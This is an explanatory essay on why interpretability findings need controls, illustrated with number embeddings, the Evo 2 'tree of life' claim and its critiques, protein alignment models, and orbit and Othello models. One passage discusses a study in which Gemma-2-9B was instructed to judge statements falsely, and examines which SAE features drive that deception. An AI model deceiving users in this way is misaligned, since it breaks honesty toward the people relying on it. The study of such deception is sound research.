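They took the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. The Fourier transform measures the strength of each interval, or period. For period *T*, it is the squared length of

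*F* = (1/√*N*) Σₙ *e*(*n*) exp(−2π*in*/*T*)

where *e*(*n*) is the embedding of the number *n* and *N* is 1,000. Models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 all had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Earlier researchers had taken such spikes as a sign that models learn arithmetic structure. A period of 2, for instance, seems to separate even numbers from odd ones, and a period of 10 seems to group numbers by their last digit.

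But the same spikes appeared when the team counted how often each number occurred in the training text, without using a model. People probably write round numbers more often than others, which would be enough to create a repeating pattern.

To see whether the spikes meant anything more, the team trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. One was a transformer and another was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. Both developed the spikes, and the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger. A linear probe identified the last digit of about 87% of numbers from the transformer's embeddings, but with the LSTM's embeddings it did no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

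Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for such a probe to work but not sufficient. A simplified version of their argument represents each number by a single value,

*e*(*n*) = *Ar* + *Bm*

where *r* is the last digit and *m* is the rest of the number, so 47 has *r* = 7 and *m* = 4. Let *A* be 1. If *B* is 0.001, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and all those ending in 8 lie between 8 and 8.1. A probe can separate them easily. If *B* is 1, the numbers ending in 7 run from 7 to 106 and those ending in 8 run from 8 to 107, so the groups overlap almost completely. The period-10 pattern is equally strong in both cases, because it depends only on the average of each group, and those averages are still 1 apart. The probe also needs the variation within each group to be small in the direction that separates the groups. By this standard, the LSTM's groups were about a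 hundred times less separable than the transformer's.

The team then changed the training text to find out where the useful structure came from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to how often each number appeared overall, the transformer kept its spikes but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers in each text with those from another text, the probe's accuracy fell from 87% to about 36%. The transformer had evidently learned about last digits from the words and other numbers nearby. The LSTM's failure depended on its design, since it learned separable groups once the team added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer.

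This kind of error could easily occur in a scientific testbed. A repeating or tree-like pattern in a model's activations may match the scientific facts only because the frequencies in the training data have the same pattern. Researchers can detect this by running the analysis on the frequencies alone, as Fu and colleagues did.

### From decodable to used

The probes for last digits show that the information is decodable, but testing whether the model uses it when it predicts text requires an intervention.

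In the experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to judge statements incorrectly. Deleting the SAE features that the model shared with a truth probe changed far more answers than deleting features that were important only for the probe. However, deleting the shared features shifted the probe's output by only 5%, compared with 24% for the probe-only features. Selecting features by their effect on the probe would therefore have picked the set with less effect on the model's answers.

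Researchers could still use the probe to find the right features, but not from its weights alone. When the team removed the probe's entire direction from the activations, 18% of the answers flipped. Deleting 16 of the shared features, out of 16,384 in the SAE, flipped 12%, while deleting 16 random features flipped about 1%. The team also chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's output on actual statements, which takes into account how active each feature is, and deleting these flipped nearly 18%.

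The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, yet removing it left 82% of the answers unchanged. The model may have had another source of the same information, like the second copy in the example with A and B, or the change may have been too small to alter most answers. A small effect from deletion is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use what was deleted.

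Researchers can also misinterpret a large effect. In one test on 800 statements, deleting the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features clearly influenced whether the model answered "True", but deleting them didn't make it honest. Researchers who counted only the flips might have thought these features were the mechanism of the deception.

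The difference between the two kinds of feature was smaller when the team chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Both halves came from the same twelve sets of statements, about subjects such as cities and inventors, so the result may not hold for other subjects. It also comes from one layer of one model.

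Interventions need their own controls. Activation patching can be biased, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which causal methods produced explanations even for random networks. A flexible enough method can search until it finds some change in the activations that has the predicted effect.

### Controls for any testbed

The following controls run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding. Each rules out a different explanation for a tool's success.

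1. Run the tool on the raw input. For a DNA model, researchers could count how often each of the 256 possible four-letter sequences occurs in a species' DNA and fit the same probe to the counts. If it does as well on these as on the model's activations, the answer was available from simple statistics and the model may have added nothing. The corrected version of CKA described earlier, which subtracts the similarity between the inputs, follows the same principle.

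2. Run the tool on untrained copies of the model. This rules out the possibility that the network's design, without any learning, makes the fact easy to recover. Randomising all the parameters tests what training as a whole contributed, while keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers added. The random parameters should have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that such copies resembled the trained model more than the model's own starting state did, so they make a stricter comparison.

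3. Shuffle the labels and repeat the entire analysis. This rules out chance and memorisation by the tool. If researchers report the best of 30 layers, they should also take the best of 30 layers for every shuffle, or they will repeat the mistake with the salmon. When the items are related, as species are, the shuffled labels also need to keep a realistic pattern of similarity among relatives.

4. Hold out whole groups, such as a branch of the evolutionary tree or a family of molecules. This rules out success that depends on close relatives of the test items being in the training data. Researchers should make every choice, including the layer and the features, without looking at the held-out groups.

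5. Intervene on the activations. Researchers should predict which outputs will change and in which direction, then compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. A successful prediction rules out the possibility that the information is decodable but idle. If nothing changes, they should also try replacing the activations with those from another input, since deletion alone can miss a pathway that has a backup.

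## Phylogeny: the tree of life in a DNA model

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire reported finding the tree of life inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Species far apart on the evolutionary tree were also far apart in the model's activations. The result inspired a similar study of how blood cells develop and started a dispute about whether Evo 2 had learned anything about evolution.

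Evo 2 comes from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, and its partners. It reads DNA one letter at a time and predicts the next. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes training on more than 9 trillion letters from genomes across all domains of life. Goodfire's study used bacteria, for which biologists have a large reference tree.

### Branch lengths and distances

On an evolutionary tree, or phylogeny, a branch's length shows how much the sequences changed along it, usually as the average number of substitutions per site. A site is one position in a sequence, and a substitution replaces the letter there with another. A length of 0.1 means an average of one substitution for every ten sites. Lengths above 1 are possible because a site can change more than once.

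The distance between two species is the sum of the branch lengths on the path between them:

*d*ᵢⱼ = Σ *l*(*b*), over all branches *b* on the path from *i* to *j*

Suppose species A and B share one ancestor, C and D share another, and a branch of length 0.1 joins the two ancestors. The branches to A and C have length 1, and those to B and D have length 0.1. The distance from A to B is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the distance from B to D is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. B is closer to D than to its sister species because A's lineage changed quickly. A short distance therefore doesn't always mean a recent common ancestor.

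Goodfire took its distances from the GTDB tree. GTDB's curators infer this tree from proteins, so the distances measure changes in amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, whereas Evo 2 reads DNA.

### How Goodfire looked for the tree

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a replication of the study, gives an account of Goodfire's method and results:

1. Goodfire chose more than 2,400 bacterial species from GTDB.
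2. It sampled regions of 4,000 letters from each genome, covering about 5% of it, and ran them through Evo 2. It recorded the activations at layer 24 of 32, where probes were best at identifying the group a species belongs to.
3. It averaged the activations over the last 2,000 letters of each region, so that the model always had at least 2,000 letters of context, and then averaged over regions. This gave one list of activations per species.
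4. It compared the cosine distances between these lists with the distances on the tree. The Spearman correlation was 0.80.
5. It built a graph that linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path along these links between every pair of species. These path lengths had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the tree distances.
6. It trained a projection of the activations into a small "flat subspace" in which the angles between species would match the tree distances. The correlation was 0.98, with about 20% of the species held out in whole clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants.

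The graph is useful if the species lie on a curved surface, because a path of short links follows the curve. But the two methods' scores don't show whether the graph helped, because 0.80 is a rank correlation and 0.78 isn't.

The last step is a form of fitted RSA. Its loss had two parts:

*L* = *L*_distance + α*L*_reconstruction

The first part penalises angles that don't match the tree. The second part, weighted by α, penalises a projection from which the original activations can't be reconstructed.

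The strength of the 0.98 as evidence depends on which species pairs Goodfire counted. If 480 of 2,400 species are held out, they form about 115,000 pairs with each other and 922,000 with training species. The pairs with training species are easier and would dominate the score if Goodfire included them. The choice of layer could also have favoured the held-out clades if the data for the probes that guided the choice included those species.

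### A replication with weaker results

The replication was a project in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team analysed 2,458 bacterial species in four and a half days, using one GPU and the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

| Distance in the model | Correlation | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.379 |
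| Flat subspace | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The team concluded that it had reproduced the qualitative finding. Every correlation was positive, and major groups such as the Alphaproteobacteria formed visible clusters in the subspace. But separating a few large groups is much easier than reproducing millions of distances.

The team offers its choice of species as one explanation for the weaker numbers. It took the species from three files of Evo 2's training data, which may contain too many bacteria from well-studied lineages, while Goodfire may have covered the tree more evenly. The uneven coverage could also have damaged the graph, because every species gets 27 neighbours, even one with few close relatives. An earlier run with fewer species looked somewhat cleaner. The team also had to guess several settings that Goodfire hadn't specified, including those for training the projection.

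They also note that they scored the projection on the same species they trained it on, so their 0.504 isn't directly comparable with Goodfire's 0.98. This difference can't explain why their score is lower, because scores on training data are normally higher. With 4,096 activations for each of only 2,458 species, a projection has a lot of freedom to fit the training data, so a score of 0.504 suggests that the optimisation stopped far from the best fit.

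Poor training can't be the whole explanation either, because the largest gap is in the cosine comparison, which needs no graph or projection. That gap must come from the species, the DNA samples, the activations or the reference distances. Most distances between the replication's species were large, with a peak between 2 and 2.5, and a set of species with more close relatives could have given a higher correlation even with the same model. Noise may also have contributed. The write-up mentions five samples per genome, and if each was one region of 4,000 letters, the five would cover only about 0.5% of a genome of 4 million letters.

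### Tree distances without a model

Critics of Goodfire's interpretation accept that the distances may exist. They argue that any system that gives similar DNA similar representations would produce them too, whether or not it had learned about evolution.

A simple model of evolution, which Jukes and Cantor proposed in 1969, shows why. Every site changes at the same rate, and each substitution is equally likely to produce any of the other three letters. If the distance between two species is *d* substitutions per site, the expected share of sites at which they differ is

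*p* = ¾(1 − e^(−4*d*/3))

| Tree distance *d* | Share of sites that differ, *p* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.698 |

At first, almost every substitution creates a new difference. Later ones often hit sites that already differ, so *p* rises more slowly and approaches 0.75, the value for two random sequences.

We can represent each sequence without a neural network by writing A as (1, 0, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0, 0), G as (0, 0, 1, 0) and T as (0, 0, 0, 1), and joining the codes for all the sites into one list. The dot product of two lists is the number of sites that match, so their cosine distance is exactly *p*. Since *p* always rises with *d*, this representation ranks all pairs of species correctly by distance if the sequences are long enough, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 with the tree. The Pearson correlation is 0.94 for the four distances in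 the table.

Even the curved surface appears without a model. A direct comparison of two species at distance 1 gives 0.552. If there were other species at every 0.1 between them, the ten short links would add up to 0.94, much closer to the true distance. At distance 2, the direct comparison gives 0.698 and twenty links give 1.87. Real species sit at the tips of the tree, so paths through them include detours, but the same principle applies. A graph that straightens distances may be correcting for repeated substitutions, which also affect the raw sequences.

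The toy case also suggests why distant species are hard to rank. As *d* increases from 2 to 2.5, *p* rises only from 0.698 to 0.723. With 1,000 sites, random variation in *p* has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so these two distances are easy to confuse.

### What averaging leaves behind

Goodfire's averaging blocks the simplest shortcut, because the regions sampled from two species usually come from different parts of their genomes, so the letters don't line up site by site. Goodfire also tried to separate ancestry from sequence similarity. Critics reply that the overall composition of the genome could still explain the result after both steps.

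Composition includes the proportion of G and C and the frequencies of *k*-mers, which are runs of *k* letters. Related species tend to have similar frequencies, partly because they inherit the same biases in how their DNA mutates. Tracking these frequencies can help a model predict DNA, since they indicate which letters are likely to come next.

A rough calculation shows how well composition could imitate a tree. Suppose each of *K* frequencies drifts independently, in small random steps, as lineages evolve. For any one frequency, the squared difference between two species is then proportional, on average, to their distance on the tree. Adding up all *K* gives

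average of Σₖ(*f*ᵢₖ − *f*ⱼₖ)² = *K*σ²*d*ᵢⱼ

where *f*ᵢₖ is frequency *k* in species *i* and σ² is the rate of drift. Individual pairs vary around this average with a relative standard deviation of √(2/*K*). With one frequency, that is 141%, which makes the distance nearly useless for a single pair. With 10 it is 45%, and with 256, one for each possible run of four letters, it is only 9%.

Real frequencies are much less informative than 256 independent ones, because a rise in G and C changes most of them at once and unrelated species can end up with similar compositions. Composition could still produce a strong correlation with the tree, but only a measurement on the same genomes would show whether it could reach 0.80 or 0.98.

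Some of Evo 2's distances do seem to depend mainly on composition. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, tested how the model handles the two strands of DNA. The strands run in opposite directions, with A opposite T and C opposite G, so AACG on one strand pairs with its reverse complement, CGTT, on the other. Raju calculated the distances between Evo 2's representations of many sequences, did the same for their reverse complements, and correlated the two distance matrices. If the model had learned the pairing rule, the correlation should be high for any DNA. It was 0.88 for real DNA but only 0.14 for artificial sequences.

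To find out why, Raju shuffled real sequences of 1,000 letters while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurred. This destroyed genes and everything else that depends on longer stretches of DNA. The shuffled sequences still recovered 97% of the difference in score between real and random DNA. Sequences that matched only the average pair frequencies of the whole collection recovered 3%. The high score on real DNA therefore came from each sequence's own pair frequencies.

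Raju concludes that Evo 2's representations work like histograms of *k*-mers and that the model hasn't learned the symmetry between strands. The experiment doesn't fully support the first conclusion, because distance matrices can miss information that accounts for little of the variation in the activations. Raju also didn't test evolutionary trees, but Goodfire's cosine distances are the same kind of measure, so the experiment makes composition a plausible explanation for at least part of the 0.80. The experiment is less informative about the 0.98, because a trained projection can pick out information that accounts for little of the variation.

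### Whether a compact map is evidence of use

One reply to the critics is that the important discovery was a compact, detectable shape, whatever it represents. On this view, the result shows something about how models organise information, and the shape's compactness is some evidence that the model uses it.

The critics consider this weak evidence because they would expect a detectable shape in either case. They draw an analogy to a computer running a video game. Someone might well be able to train a probe on the computer's memory to detect whether the player is tired, perhaps from slower button presses, even though the game contains no code that calculates tiredness.

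They add that a small subspace isn't surprising, because even a random projection roughly preserves distances. But with the ten dimensions the replication used, a random projection would typically put squared distances off by 45% and distances off by about 22%, because the formula √(2/*K*) also applies to projections onto *K* random directions. That is a large error when most of the distances are similar, so a score of 0.98 would require better directions than random ones.

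However, training can find better directions in any data that contain the distances, and *k*-mer counts may contain them. The informative comparison would be with a projection of the same size trained on *k*-mer counts from the same species. If that projection also scored 0.98 on held-out clades, Goodfire's method would have correctly shown that tree distances are decodable, but it would not have found anything Evo 2 added to the information already in the DNA. Treating the result as a map of evolution that the model had learned would then be a false positive.

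### Comparing trees instead of distances

Critics also argue that biologists use phylogenies mainly for their branching order and branch lengths, which a correlation between distances summarises poorly. They suggest building a tree from the model's representations and comparing it with the reference tree.

The four species from the earlier example show how much the correlation can miss. The table gives the tree distances and the share of sites that would differ under the Jukes–Cantor model.

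| Pair | Tree distance | Share of sites that differ |
|---|---|---|
| BD | 0.3 | 0.247 |
| AB | 1.1 | 0.577 |
| CD | 1.1 | 0.577 |
| AD | 1.2 | 0.599 |
| BC | 1.2 | 0.599 |
| AC | 2.1 | 0.704 |

The two columns put the pairs in exactly the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.91.

Biologists can recover the branching order of four species from their distances by comparing three sums: AB + CD, AC + BD and AD + BC. On the true tree, the smallest sum identifies the two pairs of sister species, because the other two sums count the middle branch twice. The tree distances give sums of 2.2, 2.4 and 2.4, which correctly pair A with B and C with D. The raw differences give 1.15, 0.95 and 1.20, which wrongly pair A with C and B with D. Repeated substitutions have shrunk the long distance between A and C so much that the two look like sister species. The distances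 between a model's representations could therefore have a perfect rank correlation with the tree distances and still produce the wrong tree.

In *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Evo 2 and several models trained on proteins. They calculated the Euclidean distances between the models' representations of related sequences and built a tree from them with neighbour joining, a standard method that groups sequences step by step. They then compared its branching order with that of a published tree.

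They compared trees using the normalised Robinson–Foulds distance. Removing an internal branch splits a tree's species into two groups. The distance is the number of splits found in only one of the trees, divided by the two trees' combined number of splits. Two fully branching trees of 10 species have seven such splits each, so if they share two, the distance is 10/14, or 0.71. It ranges from 0 for trees with identical branching to 1 for trees with no splits in common.

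The benchmark contained 1,533 trees from TreeBase, a collection of published trees, and 9,586 trees of gene families from TreeFam. Lower scores are better.

| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and standard tree-building software | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Counting differences between sequences | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ESM2, 650 million parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ProGen2, 6.4 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.82 |
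| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In both collections, Evo 2 did worse than simply counting differences. ESM2, a protein model, did worse on TreeBase but better on TreeFam. In another test, the team clustered bacterial sequences from GTDB and scored how close each cluster came to containing only one group, with 1 being perfect. Evo 2 scored 0.50 for classes (broad groups) and 0.64 for species. ESM2 scored 0.64 and 0.75.

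Phyla, the team's own model, has only 24 million parameters and reads many sequences at once. The team trained it using the three sums described above, applied to many sets of four sequences. When they trained the same design to predict hidden amino acids instead, its scores worsened to 0.83 and 0.79. This supports their view that ordinary training doesn't reliably make the distances between representations follow a tree. However, the distances used to train Phyla were based on the share of matching positions in aligned sequences. Using distances from trees instead didn't significantly improve the results, which fits the critics' argument that aligned sequences already contain much of the answer.

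These results don't refute Goodfire's. The benchmark consists of proteins, while Evo 2 learned from DNA, so the inputs may have suited it poorly. Each tree also covers single sequences, whereas Goodfire averaged over many parts of a genome. The team compared the original representations, which could give a poor tree even if a trained projection of them would give a good one. They fine-tuned ESM2 to produce better trees, without meaningful gains, but report no such test for Evo 2. The reference trees are also uncertain, and may favour the standard software because biologists built them with similar methods.

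### Models that read alignments

Some protein models receive evolutionary information more directly. Their input is an alignment, a table with one related protein in each row and matching positions in the same column. *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (2022) examined attention in one such model, MSA Transformer. Attention determines how much information the model takes from each part of its input. The study found that simple combinations of the attention between rows correlate strongly with the number of positions at which two proteins differ. Anyone can count these differences in the alignment, so the result shows that the model tracks similarity between proteins, but not that it reconstructs their history.

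Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* (2026) goes a step further with a newer model, MSA Pairformer, because it tests use as well as decodability. The model focuses on one protein in the alignment and, in each of its 22 layers, gives every other protein a weight. The researchers inferred evolutionary trees for 5,413 protein families and used a linear regression to predict each protein's distance from the chosen one:

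*d*ᵢ = β₁*w*ᵢ₁ + β₂*w*ᵢ₂ + … + β₂₂*w*ᵢ₂₂ + β₀

Here *w*ᵢ₁ is the weight of protein *i* in the first layer, and so on. On average, the weights explained about three-quarters of the variation in distance, but this varied widely between families. The team fitted and scored the regression on the same proteins, but each family had at least 200 proteins for 22 weights, and the score corrected for the number of weights.

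The researchers then replaced the model's weights with equal ones and measured how well it predicted which parts of a protein touch when it folds. If the model relied on evolutionary distance for this task, its predictions should have become clearly worse, but precision fell by only about 0.008 on average. On a separate, standard test set of proteins, precision was 0.553 with the model's weights and 0.552 with equal weights. Protein families whose weights matched the tree more closely didn't benefit more from using them.

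Precision changed much more for some proteins than it did on average. For one protein, it fell from 0.71 to 0.35 with equal weights, while for others it rose. Arcadia Science also suggests that the weights may matter more during training than afterwards. Equal weights still leave evolutionary information in the alignment itself, so the experiment shows only that these particular weights are mostly unnecessary for this task.

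The study also shows how uncertain a reference tree can be. It compared distances from two widely used tree-building programs, FastTree and IQ-TREE, for ten small families. One set of distances explained over 98% of the variation in the other for some families, but less than 20% for others. The model's weights matched the trees well where the programs agreed and matched neither tree where they disagreed. Researchers who used only one program might have blamed the model or the regression for the poor matches.

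### Published and missing controls

Goodfire's most important published control is the test on held-out clades. But composition also varies systematically across clades, so a projection based on composition could pass the same test. The following controls would help distinguish phylogeny from composition as the explanation. For most of them, the replication reports no results, either its own or Goodfire's.

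| Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Score held-out clades | Goodfire reports 0.98, and the replication scored only training species |
| Train the same projection on *k*-mer counts | None in the replication or its account of Goodfire's study |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of Evo 2 | None in the replication or its account of Goodfire's study |
| Fit a tree with shuffled species | None in the replication or its account of Goodfire's study |
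| Build a tree and compare its branching order | Ektefaie and colleagues tested Evo 2 on proteins, but not on genome averages |
| Change the activations and observe the predictions | Arcadia Science did this with MSA Pairformer, but not with Evo 2 |

Evo 2 may also have learned part of the phylogeny from labels in its training data. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* notes that the data for midtraining, a later stage of training, contain tags that name each species' taxonomic groups, such as its domain and phylum. The replication team left the tags out of the sequences they gave the model because the tags would have revealed the labels. But Evo 2 could still have learned to associate these names with DNA during midtraining and used them to organise its representations. The tags don't include branch lengths, so they couldn't have supplied the whole tree. Repeating the analysis on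 a version of Evo 2 saved before midtraining would show how much the tags contributed.

Intervening on Evo 2 would be harder. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, which describes earlier work on SAE features, reports promising but preliminary attempts to steer the DNA the model generates. To test whether the model uses the flat subspace, researchers could move the activations for one species towards those of another within it. If the model does use it, its predictions should become more typical of the second species. This wouldn't settle what the subspace represents, because changing a representation of composition would also change which letters the model predicts. Researchers would therefore need to choose two species with similar composition but distant positions on the tree, and look for changes that composition can't explain, such as a preference for a version of a gene found only in the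 second species' clade.

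## Physics: planetary orbits and fluid flow

Simulated orbits avoid the uncertainty of an inferred evolutionary tree, but more than one correct theory predicts them, which is a drawback in a testbed.

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses with a force that attracts any two bodies to each other:

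*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between the bodies and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next, but Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples. Researchers have asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns anything like Newton's law.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million planetary systems with up to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. On new systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

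That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because planets move little between observations. Predicting that a planet will stay at its last observed position explains more than 99.8% of the variation around its average position. But the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's for predictions one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

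The team devised the inductive bias probe to find out what the model had learned besides prediction. Researchers fine-tune the model on a small new task and look at how it fills in the answers it wasn't given, whereas other probes read activations. Many rules fit a handful of examples, so the rule the model applies reveals its inductive bias, the assumptions it tends to make.

The theory under test specifies which facts about an input matter. Together these make up the input's state, φ(*x*). In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Let *m*_D(*x*) be the model's answer for input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. If there are finitely many states and every answer is yes or no, two scores describe the model's behaviour across many datasets:

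R-IB = P(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same answer, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states tend to get different answers. A model that always outputs yes has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so researchers need both measures.

Orbits vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues used a numerical version for them. For each pair of inputs, they calculated

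*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −average over *D* of (*m*_D(*x*) − *m*_D(*x*′))²

which is close to zero if the model gives the two inputs similar answers on every task. They calculated the same quantity, *I*\*, for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. They then grouped the pairs by their oracle values and averaged the transformer's values in each group:

IB(*s*₁, *s*₂) = average of *I*(*x*, *x*′) over pairs with *s*₁ ≤ *I*\*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *s*₂

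If a model extrapolates from the state as the oracle does, a plot of these averages against the oracle's values follows the diagonal.

The team created 100 synthetic tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the correct answer was a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each task. The plot was far from the diagonal. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

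### Nonsensical force laws

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational forces directly. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions.

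The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Another was sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the predictions of an oracle that knew the true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. They call the samples "galaxies", but each was a random selection of 1,000 points from the same test set. The five formulas may therefore reflect an unstable search rather than five laws in the model. If predictions follow no simple formula, the search can return a different bad approximation each time. The oracle shows that the search works on good predictions, so the experiment is strong evidence that the transformer's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but much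 weaker evidence about what they follow instead.

### Legal moves instead of the board

The team ran the yes-or-no version of the probe on models trained on Othello games. The models almost always predicted legal moves (99.9% of the time for the transformer). For each task, the team gave every board position a random label, so different move sequences that led to the same position had the same label. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer's R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB was 0.62.

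The models were more likely to confuse two different boards when both allowed the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the team fine-tuned a model to draw the whole board, the model often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that a linear probe can recover the board from an Othello model's activations. The board can be decodable even if the model mostly relies on legal moves when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues argue that ordinary probes can't show which of several decodable descriptions a model uses.

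However, the inductive bias probe also needs calibration. An untrained transformer that learned the same tasks from scratch had an R-IB of 0.71 and a D-IB of 0.84, scoring at least as well as the trained one. Yet training on Othello clearly helped with other questions about the board. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer correctly judged which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

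Vafa and colleagues write that models with better scores did better on such questions, but they report only the absolute values of the correlations. They summarise the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB). When recalculated from their published results for all ten models, the correlations between this ratio and accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three questions, so models with better scores did worse. Without one extreme case, an untrained recurrent network, the correlations are still around −0.5. For Othello, at least, a high probe score did not indicate that a model could make better use of the board.

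### Newtonian and Keplerian models

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to its 7,000 coordinate bins. Each bin starts with a random embedding, so the model has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. A linear probe on the trained embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. If all bins count equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 astronomical units (AU), or 11 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, on an axis 100 AU long.

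The 0.86 measures how easy the map of space is to read from the embeddings, and may underestimate how much information about position the model has. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't calculate gravity without an accurate map, but a linear probe can miss a map stored in another form, and the model's precise forecasts show that it could distinguish the bins somehow.

They made three changes in new, simpler simulations with one planet and a fixed sun:

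1. They gave the transformer continuous coordinates instead of bins, so nearby positions had similar inputs from the start.
2. They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors accumulated when the model used its own predictions as inputs, and planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space.
3. They varied the context length, the number of past positions the model could use.

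With the first two changes, the models made better forecasts than tuned versions that used bins. The context length affected what linear probes could find:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The unexplained variation is 10% at 0.9 and 0.1% at 0.999, a hundredfold difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model with a short context learned Newton's approach and the model with a long context learned Kepler's. The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range forecasts, which they attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise.

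Two positions are enough for a Newtonian forecast. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, *M* is the sun's mass and Δ*t* is the time between observations, then

**r**_next ≈ 2**r**_now − **r**_previous − Δ*t*² *GM***r**_now/‖**r**_now‖³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A Keplerian model would instead use many past positions to estimate the ellipse and then move the planet along it.

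### Two correct theories for the same orbit

Physics doesn't determine which of these methods a model should contain. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, planets didn't attract one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and Kepler's description was sufficient. This affects how we should read their result, because their 100 tasks used weighted sums of Newtonian quantities. A model that stored each orbit as an ellipse could have contained all the information needed for these tasks and still performed poorly on them, because positions and velocities are complicated functions of an ellipse's parameters.

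A true physical law therefore may not help a model predict orbits, and a tool that finds no representation of force in an orbit model may be right. To create a case where the model needs something like Newton's law, researchers could simulate planets heavy enough to pull one another off their ellipses. Kepler's and Newton's theories would then predict different paths.

The two sets of quantities are also easy to convert into each other. If a planet is at distance *r* from the sun and has speed *v*, half the length of its ellipse is

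*a* = 1/(2/*r* − *v*²/*GM*)

and half the width is

*b* = |*xv*_y − *yv*_x| √(*a*/*GM*)

where *x* and *y* are the planet's coordinates and *v*_x and *v*_y are the components of its velocity. Suppose *GM* = 1 and the planet is at (1, 0) with a velocity of (0, 1.2). Then *a* = 1/(2 − 1.44) = 1.79 and *b* = 1.2 × √1.79 = 1.60. In the other direction, the ellipse and the planet's place on it give its distance from the sun, and so the force.

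A model given two positions can estimate the velocity, so its inputs already contain most of what a probe needs to recover the ellipse. A model given 100 positions has the planet's current position in its input. Liu and colleagues set *GM* to 1 for every orbit, so the current position alone determines the force per unit of mass. A probe's R² of 0.9 for the ellipse's parameters or the force is therefore no evidence that the model uses them.

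Even a probe result of 0.999 doesn't settle the question, because Liu and colleagues reported the best layer for each quantity and didn't test untrained models or fit the same probes to the raw positions. The contrast between the two models does suggest that context length changes which quantities are easiest to read from the activations, but showing that the models forecast in different ways requires an intervention.

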